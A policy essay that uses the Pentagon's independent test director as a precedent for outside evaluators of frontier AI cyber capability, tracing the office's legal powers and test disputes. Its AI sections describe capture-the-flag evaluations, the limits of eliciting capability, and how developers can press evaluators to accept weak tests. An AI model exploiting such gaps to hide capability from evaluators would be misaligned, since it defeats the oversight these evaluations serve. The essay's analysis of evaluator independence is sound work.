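# The Pentagon's independent test director as a precedent for evaluators of AI cyber capability

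## What operational testing is, and who puts pressure on testers

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, here called the test director, is a civilian official in the US Defense Department who oversees the field testing of new weapons before the department buys them in quantity. Congress created the post in 1983 and kept it separate from the officials who develop and buy weapons. The test director advises the Secretary of Defense but also reports to Congress. The director's staff is called the test office here and DOT&E in most American sources.

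More recently, governments and private bodies have begun to test whether AI models can find weaknesses in software, exploit them and work their way through a network, as a cyberattacker would. They focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable of their time, and usually get them from the developers, the companies that train and release them. In both kinds of testing, people can lose money, time or their careers over a bad result, and those people often have power over the tester. The test director has had legal protection against that power for more than forty years, which makes the post a trial of how well such protection works.

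### One missile, two kinds of test

The Navy's SLAM-ER, a missile that F/A-18 jets fire at land targets, went through both kinds of test that major weapons undergo, and ran into trouble moving from the first to the second. *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes the case in a comparison of four weapon programs with five large companies.

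A program office ran the SLAM-ER missile program. Program offices are the groups of officials who develop and buy a given weapon, and their superiors judge them on its cost, its schedule and whether the program survives. A weapon first goes through developmental testing, which checks whether it meets the technical specifications in the contract. Contractors, laboratories and parts of the armed services run these tests, starting with components and ending with the whole system. SLAM-ER had more than 6,000 of them. But the test plan did not cover serious faults that the Navy already knew about from the missile's predecessor, and the tests of the complete missile took place in unrealistic conditions, which hid some of its limits.

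Operational testing, by contrast, checks whether the weapon works for troops in combat conditions. Each armed service has its own operational test organization, separate from the program office, and the test director oversees them all. Ordinary users operate the weapon in these tests. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), by an expert panel of the National Research Council, describes tests planned for the Longbow Apache helicopter in which typical users faced realistic challenges by day and by night under different attack scenarios. A weapon can fail operational testing because its crews were poorly trained or used the wrong tactics, even if every part meets the contract.

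The SLAM-ER missile failed its operational test. Two test organizations criticized it, approval for production came into doubt, and program officials concluded that the test staff wanted the missile canceled. Engineers redesigned it, and it went through a second operational test.

The full-rate decision, whether to buy a weapon in quantity, was at stake. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, from the Pentagon's acquisition school, DAU, describes the current sequence. Developmental testing comes before production begins. The department then buys a small early batch (low-rate initial production), runs the operational test, and only then decides on full-rate production. The U.S. Code bars a major program from going past the early batch until initial operational testing is complete. Senior officials making the full-rate decision weigh the testers' reports alongside costs and changes in the threat.

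The Pentagon almost never cancels a weapons program because it failed operational testing. The National Research Council panel knew of only four cancellations in the largest class of programs, over twelve years, for which many observers thought such a failure was a main reason. A weapon that fails usually goes back to development, so a program office mostly has to fear delay, extra cost and unwelcome attention, which are enough to matter.

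### How much testing is enough

A test is adequate if it is realistic enough and large enough to support the conclusion drawn from it. The National Research Council panel used a worked example to show why deciding how large a test should be involves more than statistics.

Suppose the department plans to buy 1,000 missiles, each of which should come within lethal range of its target at least 80 percent of the time. Testers want to estimate the true rate to within 5 percentage points, with 90 percent confidence. The standard formula for the number of firings is n₀ = z²p(1 − p)/d², where z is 1.645 (the value for 90 percent confidence), p is 0.8 and d is 0.05. This gives 174 firings after rounding up. The correction for a finite stock, n = n₀/(1 + (n₀ − 1)/1,000), reduces the number to 148. Nobody would approve a test that used up about 15 percent of the arsenal.

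With 20 firings, the same calculation gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. A missile that hits 16 times out of 20 might have a true hit rate anywhere from 65 to 95 percent. Splitting the 20 firings between day and night, or between easy and hard targets, makes each estimate less precise.

The panel concluded that when complex weapons are tested with reasonable resources, standard statistical measures often cannot by themselves support a finding that a weapon is effective and suitable. Somebody has to judge which conditions matter and how little evidence is acceptable. DOT&E describes adequate testing as testing that shows where a weapon performs well and where it has deficiencies. This description is sensible, but somebody still has to make the same judgment each time. A program office that could make it alone would be setting the standard for testing its own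 weapon.

### Why a program office prefers a late, small or easy test

The National Research Council panel wrote that program managers win promotion by getting their programs to the next milestone. The panel admitted that its picture was slightly exaggerated, and it assumed that the people involved were conscientious and doing their best for their country and their jobs. GAO reached much the same view from its four cases. A weapon program has to win funding every budget year, and people looking for something to cut judge it by its test results. An undiscovered fault can therefore be better for a program than a known one, because the program's sponsors can keep quoting the performance they project.

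A late test helps a program because the money has already been spent. The Army signed a five-year contract for about 6,700 cargo trailers without first testing the design, then learned that the trailers damaged the trucks that towed them. Most of the trailers went into storage. A small test helps because testing and development share a budget, so it leaves more money for development. The panel observed that the programs in the worst trouble may have the smallest test budgets. In one example of easy testing, planners of the F-22 fighter's avionics tests assumed a software error rate of 15 percent, although earlier aircraft had shown rates of 60 and 100 percent.

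The last opportunity for pressure comes when people write up the result. After some tests, a "scoring conference" of six to eight people, including representatives of the program manager, decides whether to count each apparent failure or exclude it from the regular evaluation. Excluding failures can make a report more favorable even if no one edits its text.

Managers sometimes overrule testers' objections. After the first flight of DarkStar, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, testers questioned its stability. Managers went ahead to keep to the schedule, and the aircraft crashed on its second flight.

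Some of GAO's evidence weakens the case for powerful outside testers. One program manager told GAO that testers had insisted on testing against requirements the customer no longer held to, because the regulations let them defend doing so. At Boeing and Intel, GAO found testers with great influence that did not come from their place in the organization or from a power to withhold approval. Managers listened because the company bore the cost of missed faults. A flaw in the original Pentium chip had cost Intel about $500 million in replacements. GAO therefore advised the Pentagon to focus more on earlier testing and better incentives than on stronger outside testers. In December 2025, GAO still reported that the armed services' test policies generally did not reflect leading practices beyond those already in department-wide policy.

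AI developers are also commercial firms, but that isn't enough reason to rely on their own testers, because they may not have to pay for a failure as Intel did. When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer first. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders bear the effects of systems they have little ability to examine. Liability or lost customers might make the developer bear some of the loss, but nobody can count on it.

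### The same roles in an AI cyber evaluation

A common form of AI cyber evaluation is the capture-the-flag task. The evaluator hides a "flag", such as a short string of text, in a computer system. The model gets software tools and a procedure for using them, and it has to break in and find the flag. A program can score the attempt. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains the method. The British government's institute for testing frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), wrote it before taking that name in February 2025.

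The developer supplies the model and acts as both contractor and program office, since it builds the product and decides when to sell it. Its own staff run tests that roughly correspond to developmental testing. An outside evaluator may then build a separate test. This evaluator may be a government body, such as UK AISI, or a private or nonprofit organization, called a third-party evaluator. For example, OpenAI has used a firm named Irregular to run capture-the-flag tests on its models.

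The developer is also usually the first to read the results. UK AISI aims to report them before release so that the developer can strengthen its safeguards, and they also inform the British government. The public may see a few lines in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards were inconsistent, often gave little detail about methods, and sometimes did not identify the evaluator.

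For an AI model, the equivalent of the full-rate production decision is the decision to release, which the developer makes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, describes a two-stage risk assessment carried out by internal teams, which outside assessments can complement. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise treats outside evaluations as additional evidence. UK AISI itself considered the science too young for its tests to certify a system as safe, which is a fair reason for caution about making release depend on a pass mark, but a weaker reason for letting a company release a model before the evaluator has finished.

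Test adequacy is also a different problem for AI evaluators. A capture-the-flag run, unlike a missile test, uses up no weapon, so they can repeat it many times. But they struggle to find out how much a model can do when a skilled attacker tries to get the most out of it. UK AISI wants a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and the means to train the model further on the task. Without these, an evaluator may record a low score and be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

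A program office wants its missile to hit, but an AI developer in a hurry to release may prefer that its model score low on attack skills, because a high score can mean delay or costly safeguards. A test that fails to bring out the model's full ability then suits the developer. This will not always hold, since developers also like to advertise capability. When the evaluator is testing the safeguards instead, a weak attack on them suits the developer.

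The product also keeps changing after the decision. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, concluded that the Air Force's sharp division between developmental and operational testing does not work for AI, which engineers keep retraining as conditions change. A developer can also give a released model a new tool or loosen a filter, so a test result from the month before may no longer apply.

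### How to press a tester

Most of what outsiders know about the developers' side comes from Brundage and colleagues. Several of them work for organizations that do such assessments, so they have first-hand knowledge and also a stake in the remedy.

Developers can most plainly put pressure on evaluators by controlling access to their models. Most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has, and those who get more depend on the developer's goodwill, so an evaluator may wonder whether a harsh report will lose it access to the next model. Limiting the time for testing is almost as effective. UK AISI planned for light automated tests lasting a few days, standard tests of one to two weeks, and deep tests of several weeks with human experts. A developer that hands over a model ten days before launch therefore rules out a deep test before launch. The institute partly protects itself by designing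 its tests, and even drafting its reports, before the model arrives.

An evaluator can face financial pressure even when its fee does not depend on the result, because it may want to be hired again. Auditors in other fields treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides about 10 or 15 percent of their fees. An AI evaluator could find it hard to keep each client below that share because there are so few frontier developers. Donations could replace fees, but a commentary in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient.

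The contract can also settle, before testing starts, what the evaluator may examine, what it must keep secret and whether it may publish. Developers generally negotiate these terms one by one and in confidence, though OpenAI has disclosed some of its own. A contract may also leave the developer free to record the evaluator's test questions, which it can then use to prepare its next model. Finally, the developer may review the evaluator's text before publication. It has good reason to correct errors and protect real secrets, but the review also gives it a chance to argue for softening a conclusion.

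A government can put pressure on its own evaluator in other ways. It can replace the evaluator's head or leave the post empty, cut the staff, and shorten the list of things the evaluator may test. It can also classify a report, sometimes for sound security reasons. A minister might do any of this to protect a favored weapon or to keep a developer's investment in the country. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test office's staff by more than half, according to the advocacy group POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. A government evaluator with no legal right of access to the models can come under pressure from both its minister and the developers whose cooperation it needs.

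### The seven protections

Seven protections bear on these pressures. Each has a plain form in the testing of weapons.

1. *Appointment and removal.* Someone other than the officials under test chooses the tester, and nobody can dismiss the tester merely for a bad result. The President appoints the test director, for example, and the Senate has to confirm the choice, as DOT&E explains.
2. *Reporting and publication.* The tester can send findings, in the tester's own words, to people outside the chain of command and to the public. Under the U.S. Code, Congress gets the test director's report on a weapon with the same content as the Secretary of Defense gets.
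3. *Access.* The tester can watch tests and see data without relying on the goodwill of whoever is under test. If the test director asks, the armed services have to admit observers, under *Title 10, §139* of the U.S. Code.
4. *Control of test adequacy.* The tester decides, before a test begins, whether it is realistic and large enough. A tester with this power could refuse a plan to fire a missile five times, in daylight, at a target that does not move.
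5. *Impartial contractors.* Firms that help to run or analyze a test have no stake in the product. The company that designed a missile's seeker, the part that finds the target, could not score the seeker's misses.
6. *Staff and money.* The tester has enough people and funds, from a source that those under test cannot shut off. The National Research Council panel proposed that the test director, with the Secretary's approval, should be able to draw on reserve funds for extra tests.
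7. *Effect on the decision.* Whoever decides on purchase or release has to wait for the tester's findings. The Pentagon, for instance, cannot take a final decision to move a major weapon beyond low-rate production until the test director has submitted a report, although it can go ahead after a bad one.

An evaluator may have several of these and still be vulnerable to pressure, since full access to a model is little help if a minister can close the evaluator's office. It matters which of the seven Congress gave the test director, and whether they worked when a program office or a Secretary of Defense pushed back. It is harder to say whether they would also work for people who test AI models, because the Pentagon tests weapons it is buying for itself, while an AI evaluator tests somebody else's product.

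## 1970 to 1994: how Congress created the test director and strengthened the law

In 1969 President Nixon appointed a group of outsiders, the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, to study how the Defense Department worked and how it developed and bought weapons. Gilbert Fitzhugh, the chairman of the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, led the panel. Its July 1970 report made 113 recommendations in 237 pages, and Time described it as one of the most critical studies of a government department ever undertaken. The report gave operational testing a prominent place, according to Defense AT&L (2014), a Pentagon magazine on acquisition. A separate appendix, the *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970), also covered the subject.

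The economist George Stigler, who later won the Nobel prize, added his own recommendations (Acquisition Talk, *4 recommendations from George Stigler on weapons acquisition*, 2019). Stigler thought nobody yet knew whether the country's hugely expensive weapons would save it or ruin it. He called operational testing "almost non-existent" in weapons buying and wanted to give the highest priority to the panel's proposal to introduce it systematically.

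The Army and the Air Force then founded their own operational test agencies in the early 1970s. The Navy already had one. Officers in these agencies did not work for the program offices, which was an improvement. But they still belonged to the service that wanted the weapon, and their careers depended on that service.

The Pentagon had one director above the services for both developmental and operational testing. He reported to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who was also responsible for developing the weapons. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued that the director had little real authority over what the department bought. A congressional staffer quoted in the paper compared the department to students who write and grade their own exams.

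### The complaints of 1983 and the Senate's vote

Asman complained that the services often tested weapons against easy targets that did not fight back, and that officials lowered the standard when a weapon did badly. He also wrote that managers shortened test schedules to speed up production and spent test money on cost overruns, and that Congress and the public did not always get accurate results. He gave no examples of particular weapons, so the paper is better evidence of what reformers believed in 1983 than of how often these problems occurred.

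Four senators wrote the bill that became the law: David Pryor, a Democrat from Arkansas, and the Republicans William Roth, Nancy Kassebaum and Charles Grassley. Pryor named them in a speech in the Congressional Record, *Operational Test and Evaluation* (1995). Roth argued for an independent office before the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs on 23 June 1983. On 14 July the Senate voted 91 to 5 for Pryor's amendment to the defense authorization bill, according to Voteview (1983), a database of congressional votes. The final act, Public Law 98-94, was enacted on 24 September. Section 1211, which created the test director, took effect on 1 November.

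The lopsided vote may overstate how much senators cared about testing. An Aviation Week (1983) editorial, "A Bad Idea for Testing", said a small circle in Congress had taken up the proposal that spring as a cure for waste. According to the editorial, Senate leaders accepted it as a compromise because they wanted to pass the authorization bill before the August recess and keep the money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The editorial was hostile and its writer had an interest in making the support look thin, but the bargain it describes is plausible. Senator Barry Goldwater put the editorial into the Congressional Record on 28 July, according to govinfo's index entry *Goldwater, Barry (a Senator from Arizona)*.

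Opponents worried that the new office would add a layer of bureaucracy and lengthen a process that already took too long. Asman answered that it would delay only weapons that did not work. That answer was too simple, because a demanding test takes time and money whether the weapon works or not. Asman also made a better argument, that the country could not afford to waste money on poorly designed weapons while racing the Soviet Union.

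Some later accounts attribute the 1983 law to test failures that came after it. The Defense Department canceled the Army's Sergeant York antiaircraft gun in 1985, and the dispute over the Army's Bradley vehicle led to a different law in 1986. In 1995, Pryor connected the office with a war on $600 hammers and $1,000 toilet seats. Overpriced spare parts were in the news in July 1983. The issue of Aviation Week with the hostile editorial also reported that the Navy had disciplined two officers over them. The scandal may have helped the vote, but field tests would not have detected the overpricing.

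### Three sections of Title 10

The law on the test director is now mostly in three sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Section 139 sets up the office. Section 4171, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, governs the operational testing of major weapons. Section 4172 covers live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see how well it protects its crew, or fire a munition at a realistic target to see what damage it does. Older documents cite section 139 as 136a or, later, 138, section 4171 as 2399, and section 4172 as 2366.

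These moves can mislead readers about when the director got a power. In November 1989 Congress moved several rules from the director's own section to the new section 2399, including the approval of test plans and the ban on full-rate production before the director has reported. The notes in the U.S. Code record no earlier change to either rule, so both date from the original 1983 law. Section 139 today does not contain the director's strongest powers.

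### Appointment, removal and the line to the Secretary

Section 139 requires the President to appoint the test director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent, and to choose based only on fitness for the job, without regard to party. Because an active-duty officer cannot hold the post, no director is waiting for a promotion from the service whose weapon is being tested.

Only the President can remove the director, and must then tell both Houses of Congress why. The relevant section of the U.S. Code doesn't list permitted reasons, require notice or set a deadline for the explanation. Having to explain may embarrass a President who fires a director over an awkward test report, but the section contains no other legal obstacle. Asman wanted the director to serve a fixed term and wrote that the bills then before Congress provided for one, but the law does not. It also sets no deadline for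 filling a vacancy, so the post can stand empty without anyone having to explain a dismissal.

The law makes the director independent of the Pentagon's acquisition officials and their organizations. This clause was narrower at first, covering the department's chief of research and engineering and other officials responsible for research and development. In 1986, Congress began to require that the director's reports also go to an Under Secretary for Acquisition, but it did not rewrite the clause to cover officials responsible for acquisition until November 1993. For those seven years, the wording did not plainly protect the director from the official with the most obvious interest in buying weapons.

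The director has never been independent of the Secretary of Defense. The director advises the Secretary and makes test policy by the Secretary's authority. But Congress has changed how directly the two deal with each other. The 1983 law had the director report to the Secretary without anyone else's review or approval, and in 1986 Congress added the word "personally". In 1993 Congress removed the sentence about reporting, in the same act that widened the independence clause.

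In October 1994 Congress put a different sentence in its place. The director may now give views on testing directly to the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary without the approval or agreement of anyone else in the department. This was only partly a new protection, because it repaired a gap that Congress had created less than eleven months before, and it was weaker than the original. The old sentence settled who the director's boss was. Under the new one, a Secretary could probably have the director report day to day to some other official outside acquisition, as long as the director could still speak to the Secretary.

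Congress changed the director's duties again in December 2025. The first duty in section 139 is now to align operational testing with the objectives of the defense acquisition system and to carry it out in a way that supports them. A Secretary in a hurry could cite this duty to argue against a long or demanding test. A director could reply that finding a fault before the department buys 1,000 missiles supports those objectives. Congress kept the independence clause but did not say which should prevail if it conflicts with the new duty.

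### What Congress and the public can read

After the operational test of a major weapon, the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. One opinion can be favorable and the other unfavorable, because a weapon may do well in an inadequate test. Since 2006 the report must also include any other information about the weapon's capabilities that the director thinks appropriate, so a director doesn't have to reduce a mixed result to a yes or a no.

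The report goes to the Secretary, the under secretaries for acquisition and for research, and the armed services and appropriations committees of both Houses. The committees' copy must match the Secretary's in form and content. The Secretary can attach comments, including disagreements, but cannot lawfully send Congress a softer version. The rule applies only once the director submits the report, so it does not prevent anyone from pressuring the director while the report is still a draft.

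The director also writes an annual report on all operational and live-fire testing, and sends it to the Secretary, the services and Congress at the same time, by 31 January. Congress has tightened the rules for this report several times:

- Since 1994, a director who submits a classified report has to submit an unclassified version with it.
- Since 2002, the report has to assess each year's waivers of test requirements and departures from test plans, and what officials are doing about them.
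- Since 2022, the director also has to supply an unrestricted version when the main report is "controlled unclassified", a marking for material that is sensitive but not secret. Before this change, officials could have kept a report from the public without classifying it.

Even so, Congress nearly let the annual report lapse. In 2016 it scheduled the last one for January 2021. It later moved the end date to 2025 and then to 2026, and in December 2021 it removed the date.

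Section 139 requires the director to submit the unrestricted version to Congress but does not explicitly require anyone to publish it. Section 4171 has no matching rule for the reports on single weapons, which need only go to the committees. What the public learns about a given weapon may therefore depend on the annual report and on what the committees or the department choose to release. However, the director must comply with requests from Congress or any of its committees for information about operational testing, so a committee that suspects a problem doesn't have to wait for the next annual report in January.

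Section 139 now also requires the director to solicit comments on the director's reports from the service secretaries and print them in an appendix. Before 2019, the service secretaries and the Secretary of Defense could comment if they wanted to. A Senate provision, described in Wifcon's *Modification of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation Report*, a page on federal contracting law, proposed making the director ask for the services' comments. Congress adopted the idea in December 2019.

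A service that sees a critical draft can argue for gentler wording. But Congress let the director decide how long each service has to comment. If the comments come late, the director can issue the report without them and note that they are missing. The services can therefore correct errors but can't hold up the report. Under a 2017 law, each service secretary may also send the defense committees a separate response within 45 days of the annual report.

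### Records and observers

The director can see any Defense Department records or data that the director considers necessary for the job. Because the director makes this judgment, a program office cannot refuse a request by claiming the material is irrelevant. The services must also promptly report the results of all their operational tests and related studies, without waiting for a request.

The director's observers may attend the preparations for an operational test as well as the test itself. They can therefore notice things they would not see on the day of the test, such as contractors specially tuning the equipment or the crew rehearsing against the same target for a week.

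Congress later extended these rights where testing had changed. In 2008 it gave the director similar access at the Missile Defense Agency, where observers may attend any test, including developmental ones. In 2018 it added prompt access to data about the computer models and simulations that the services propose to use in operational or live-fire testing. The data includes evidence that a simulation matches reality closely enough for its purpose. Without this access, a program office could replace an expensive test with a simulation that nobody outside the office could check.

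The director's right to records covers data "in the Department of Defense". It does not clearly cover a contractor's own files unless the department has a copy, so the director's access depends partly on what the department asked for in the contract.

Since December 1987 the law has also barred the director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice. This keeps the director from judging his or her own work, which was one of the problems with the old arrangement. It also gives the director less influence early in a program, when faults are cheapest to fix. In December 2025 Congress gave the director access to the services' approved master plans and test strategies, which set out a program's testing from the start, for independent review. The director can criticize these plans, but the clause gives the director no new power to change them.

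### Approving the plan before the test

No service may begin operational testing of a major weapon until the test director has found the test plan and its expected funding adequate and approved the plan in writing. This is the director's strongest power, because a program needs that approval before it can buy the weapon in quantity. The weapon cannot go beyond low-rate production until the test is complete, and the full-rate decision has to wait for a report that the director can write only after the test.

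Since 1989 the director has also decided how many copies of a major new weapon the department will buy for operational testing. For other new weapons, the service's own test agency decides. In the National Research Council's example of 1,000 missiles, firing 20 gave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and the same formula gives about 9 points for firing 50. The director, not the program office, would decide whether the testers got 20 missiles or 50.

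A service cannot easily escape the rules by describing a weapon as a minor program, because the director can designate it as major and so subject it to the requirements for an approved plan and a report. A program office also cannot use a computer study as its operational test, because Section 4171 excludes any assessment based only on modeling, simulation or the program's own documents. The word "only" is open to dispute. A program could propose a few field trials and a great deal of simulation, and the director would then have to decide whether the mixture was adequate.

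The power has some limits. The services run the tests, and if they depart from a plan the director has signed, the director can observe this and report it to Congress but has no express power to halt the test. The director can reject a plan for having too little money, but section 4171 provides that the money comes from the funds of the weapon under test. This is fair in one way, because each program funds the testing its own weapon needs, however complicated. But the program manager still has a financial reason to want a small test.

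### Keeping the manufacturer out

The 1983 provision creating the test director had no rule about contractors. Congress added the first such rule in October 1986, when it barred contractors' employees from taking part in operational tests of their company's weapons. A company engineer who adjusts a radar between trials can make it look more reliable than it would be with an army crew in the field.

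In December 1987 Congress made an exception for contractor employees, who may take part in a test to the extent that the Secretary of Defense plans to use them to operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat. This is sensible, since a test without them would be unrealistic if the troops will depend on the company's mechanics. But it also means that the more the department plans to rely on the manufacturer, the larger the manufacturer's part in the test can be, and the Secretary makes those plans.

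In 1989 Congress barred the director from hiring any person or firm for advice on testing a system if they had helped to develop, produce or test that system for a service, a defense agency or another defense contractor. The director can waive this rule after finding in writing that there are enough safeguards for the adviser's impartiality. The Pentagon's inspector general then reviews the waiver, and the director must describe it in the annual report. The waiver exists because few people outside the industry may understand, for example, a submarine's sonar well enough to judge a test of it.

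The 1989 law also barred any contractor that had worked on a system from helping in any way to set the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating results in the system's operational test, and this rule had no waiver. For example, if a missile misses because its crew entered the wrong coordinates, the criteria determine whether the miss counts against the missile. In 1992 Congress exempted firms involved only on the government's side, and in 1994 it reworded the exemption to cover firms that had worked solely in testing for the government.

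In December 2025 Congress authorized the director to use federally funded research centers, private organizations that work mainly for the government, to plan tests, analyze data and draft reports. The centers may also give technical support to program offices. Their analysts could help fix a weapon before testing because they know how it will fail. But if the same analysts advise a program and then help judge it, that could bring back the conflict that the 1989 rules address.

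### The Bradley and the live-fire law

In the mid-1980s Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer on the Secretary of Defense's staff, fought with the Army over how to test the Bradley, an armored vehicle that carries infantry into battle. Burton wanted testers to fire realistic antitank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in combat. The Army at first favored more limited tests. This mattered because a shell that makes a small hole in an empty vehicle can set off the ammunition in a loaded one.

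In October 1986, Congress passed a general rule on live-fire testing, which is now section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Major vehicles, aircraft and other systems that protect their users must undergo realistic survivability testing before they go beyond low-rate production. The system must be "configured for combat", which Congress defined as carrying all the flammable, explosive and other dangerous materials normally on board. Testers must fire at it with the munitions it is likely to meet in combat, or similar ones, and focus mainly on casualties among the people inside. Missiles and large munitions programs must undergo a matching test of whether they destroy their targets.

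Congress also required live-fire testing to take place early enough in development for engineers to correct a design fault before the weapon goes beyond low-rate production. Section 4171 has no such requirement for operational testing, which usually takes place after the first production batch has been built.

The live-fire law gives the Secretary more control than the rules on operational testing do. The Secretary, not the test director, must by law report the results to Congress. The Secretary can also waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must explain how the department will evaluate the weapon instead. One alternative, permitted since 1994, is to fire at components and subassemblies and combine the results with simulation, design analysis and combat data. This may be the only reasonable course for a large warship or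 a very expensive aircraft, but it can miss what happens when fire spreads from one part to the next, which was the main worry about the Bradley. The President can suspend the requirements entirely in time of war or mobilization.

Congress strengthened the law twice before 1995. In 1989 it required the Secretary's report to reach Congress before a weapon could go beyond low-rate production. In 1994 it made the test director responsible for monitoring and reviewing live-fire testing, which gave an independent official a formal role in the kind of tests the Army and Burton had fought over.

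### Staff, money and the threat of repeal

Congress created the office without promising it any staff. Three years later, in October 1986, it added that the director "shall have sufficient professional staff" to carry out the duties in the law, but it did not set a number or say who decides what is sufficient. A director who thinks the staff is too small can say so in the annual report, which may include comments on test resources and funding, but section 139 gives the director no power to make anyone hire more people.

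Since 1983 the President's budget has had to show the test director's funding separately. This makes a cut easier for Congress to see than if the funding were included in the general budget of the Pentagon's headquarters, though the requirement doesn't prevent cuts.

Congress went further in December 2025, after that year's staff cut, by requiring the Secretary to ensure that the department's budget request for the office is large enough for its legal duties and that the director has enough money for contracts with the research centers. The requirement for the office's own budget covers only the request, so Congress can still appropriate less. The Secretary also has to judge whether the amount is sufficient, and is the person most able to reduce the office's staff.

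In 1995 the House National Security Committee proposed repealing section 139 as part of an effort to shrink the Pentagon's headquarters. The Senate objected unanimously in August, but in December negotiators for the two Houses were still considering repeal. Roth (Congressional Record, 1995) called the test office one of the smallest in the Pentagon and recalled that GAO had testified the year before in favor of giving independent testing more priority. He and his allies also argued that repeal would leave the duty to test weapons in place but make it unclear who was to approve the plans or write the independent evaluations.

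Section 139 survived. The sponsors were defending an office they had created, and some of their evidence was only praise, such as former Defense Secretary Dick Cheney's remark that independent testing had "saved more lives" in the 1991 Gulf War than perhaps any other initiative. Still, the episode shows that a few people in a committee and a conference could have removed the office through a long bill about other things, without having to dismiss a director or dispute a test result.

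### A bad report does not stop production

The director's report must reach the Secretary and the defense committees in Congress before the department decides on full-rate production. But the department can lawfully buy the weapon in quantity even if the director has found the testing inadequate and the weapon neither effective nor suitable for combat.

Section 4171 contains no waiting period either, so officials could make the decision the same day the committees receive the report. Congress could respond through the budget or by passing a law, but its members would have to read the report, agree with it and act while the contractor and the service argued the other side.

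The department may also begin using a weapon before the full-rate decision. Congress addressed this in 2006, according to the notes to section 4171 in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. If the department decides to put a weapon into operational use, or to release money for buying it, before the full-rate decision, the director must report as soon as practicable afterward. Early use may be right in an urgent war, because troops may be better off with an imperfect vehicle now than with a proven one in three years. But the report then comes too late to inform the decision to use or buy the weapon, and soldiers may already depend on it.

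The director can therefore delay a weapon by refusing to approve its test plan, but cannot block it for failing the test. The limit Congress set makes sense because a weapon with serious faults may still be better than what the troops have, and elected officials and those they appoint should answer for the decision to field it. As Asman argued in a 1983 Heritage paper, this meant Congress itself would have to be willing to cancel weapons that failed their tests.

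## 1985 to 2024: how the director used those powers, and at what cost

The test director's first well-known finding concerned the Sergeant York, an Army antiaircraft gun. The director reported that the gun was not "operationally effective", and the Secretary of Defense canceled it in 1985. *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, a Stimson Center essay defending the office, credits the report with prompting the cancellation. The report probably helped, but the Secretary had other reasons to cancel the gun. It had failed tests embarrassingly before the office existed, according to an October 1982 Atlantic article cited in POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

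The test office reported to Congress on 52 systems between 2006 and 2011, and the department canceled none of them, according to DOT&E's *FY 2011 Annual Report*. The director found only 36 suitable for use in the field, and only 26 met their reliability thresholds.

The office was also weak at first. GAO's *Testing Oversight* (1987) criticized the director for observing only a limited number of operational tests and for not being fully aware of conditions that influenced the results. *Weapons Testing* (GAO, 1988) examined six weapon systems and concluded that the director had some effect on testing but very little on major production decisions. GAO also warned that the tests tended to make weapons look better than they would probably be in combat. In 1989 GAO said that the reports it had reviewed were incomplete or inaccurate, and that most of their favorable assessments lacked supporting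 evidence.

The director already had the main legal powers in those years, and GAO thought the law and the department's own directives provided the structure for sound testing, so the trouble lay mostly in how the office used its powers. The Stimson Center essay blames the appointment of directors who authorized compromised tests and inaccurate reports. Legal protection from dismissal doesn't ensure that a timid director will write a harsh report.

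### The M1A2 tank and other weapons bought despite the test results

The M1A2 upgrade gave the Army's Abrams tank a separate thermal viewer for the commander, a navigation system and a command link between vehicles. In its initial operational test in 1993, the turret and main gun moved without a command, the .50 caliber machine gun fired by accident, and hot surfaces caused burns. The tank also had too many battery failures and missed its reliability threshold.

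Army testers still judged it suitable, meaning reliable, safe and maintainable enough for field use, but the director disagreed. The department approved full-rate production in 1994 anyway, according to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997).

But the director did get the tank tested again. In a letter sent to Congress with the director's report, the Secretary of Defense required the Army to run a follow-on test that the Army had called unnecessary. The Army then proposed to rely on secondary measures, but the director thought these too weak to overturn the first result and insisted on running the new tank and the old one through the same operations. In 1995 the turret again moved by itself and the tank lost power, so testers suspended the test while engineers changed the design. Testing resumed in July 1996, the faults did not recur, and the tank was found suitable.

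By then, about two years had passed since the department approved the tank for full-rate production. The director had improved the tank without delaying the purchase, which may be the most one can expect from a director with no veto. Doing so also required the Secretary's support. The services argued that the director had no authority to insist on tests after the full-rate decision or to approve the plans for them.

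The Air Force made that argument about Joint STARS, a radar aircraft that tracks targets on the ground. The aircraft had demonstrated only 18 of 71 performance criteria in testing, and the other 53 needed more work. The Air Force called it "suitable with deficiencies", while the director called it unsuitable as tested. When hills blocked the radar, the Air Force wanted to record "nothing significant to report", but the director objected that the crew had been unable to see anything.

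The department approved full-rate production in 1996 and ordered more testing, but its order did not require the director to approve the revised test plan. The Air Force's head of testing described the work as "regression testing", over which the director had no oversight role. GAO found that the Air Force did not give the director enough time to review its follow-on plans for this aircraft and for the C-17 transport.

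The C-17 also went into full-rate production with serious faults unresolved, but the Army learned from testing not to jump from close formations. The director had insisted on a large parachute drop before the production decision, though the Air Force wanted to wait until afterward. Testers found that turbulence behind C-17s in close formation could make parachutes collapse. The aircraft therefore had to fly 5.5 minutes apart, and a brigade drop that the Army wanted to finish in about 30 minutes took 2.5 hours.

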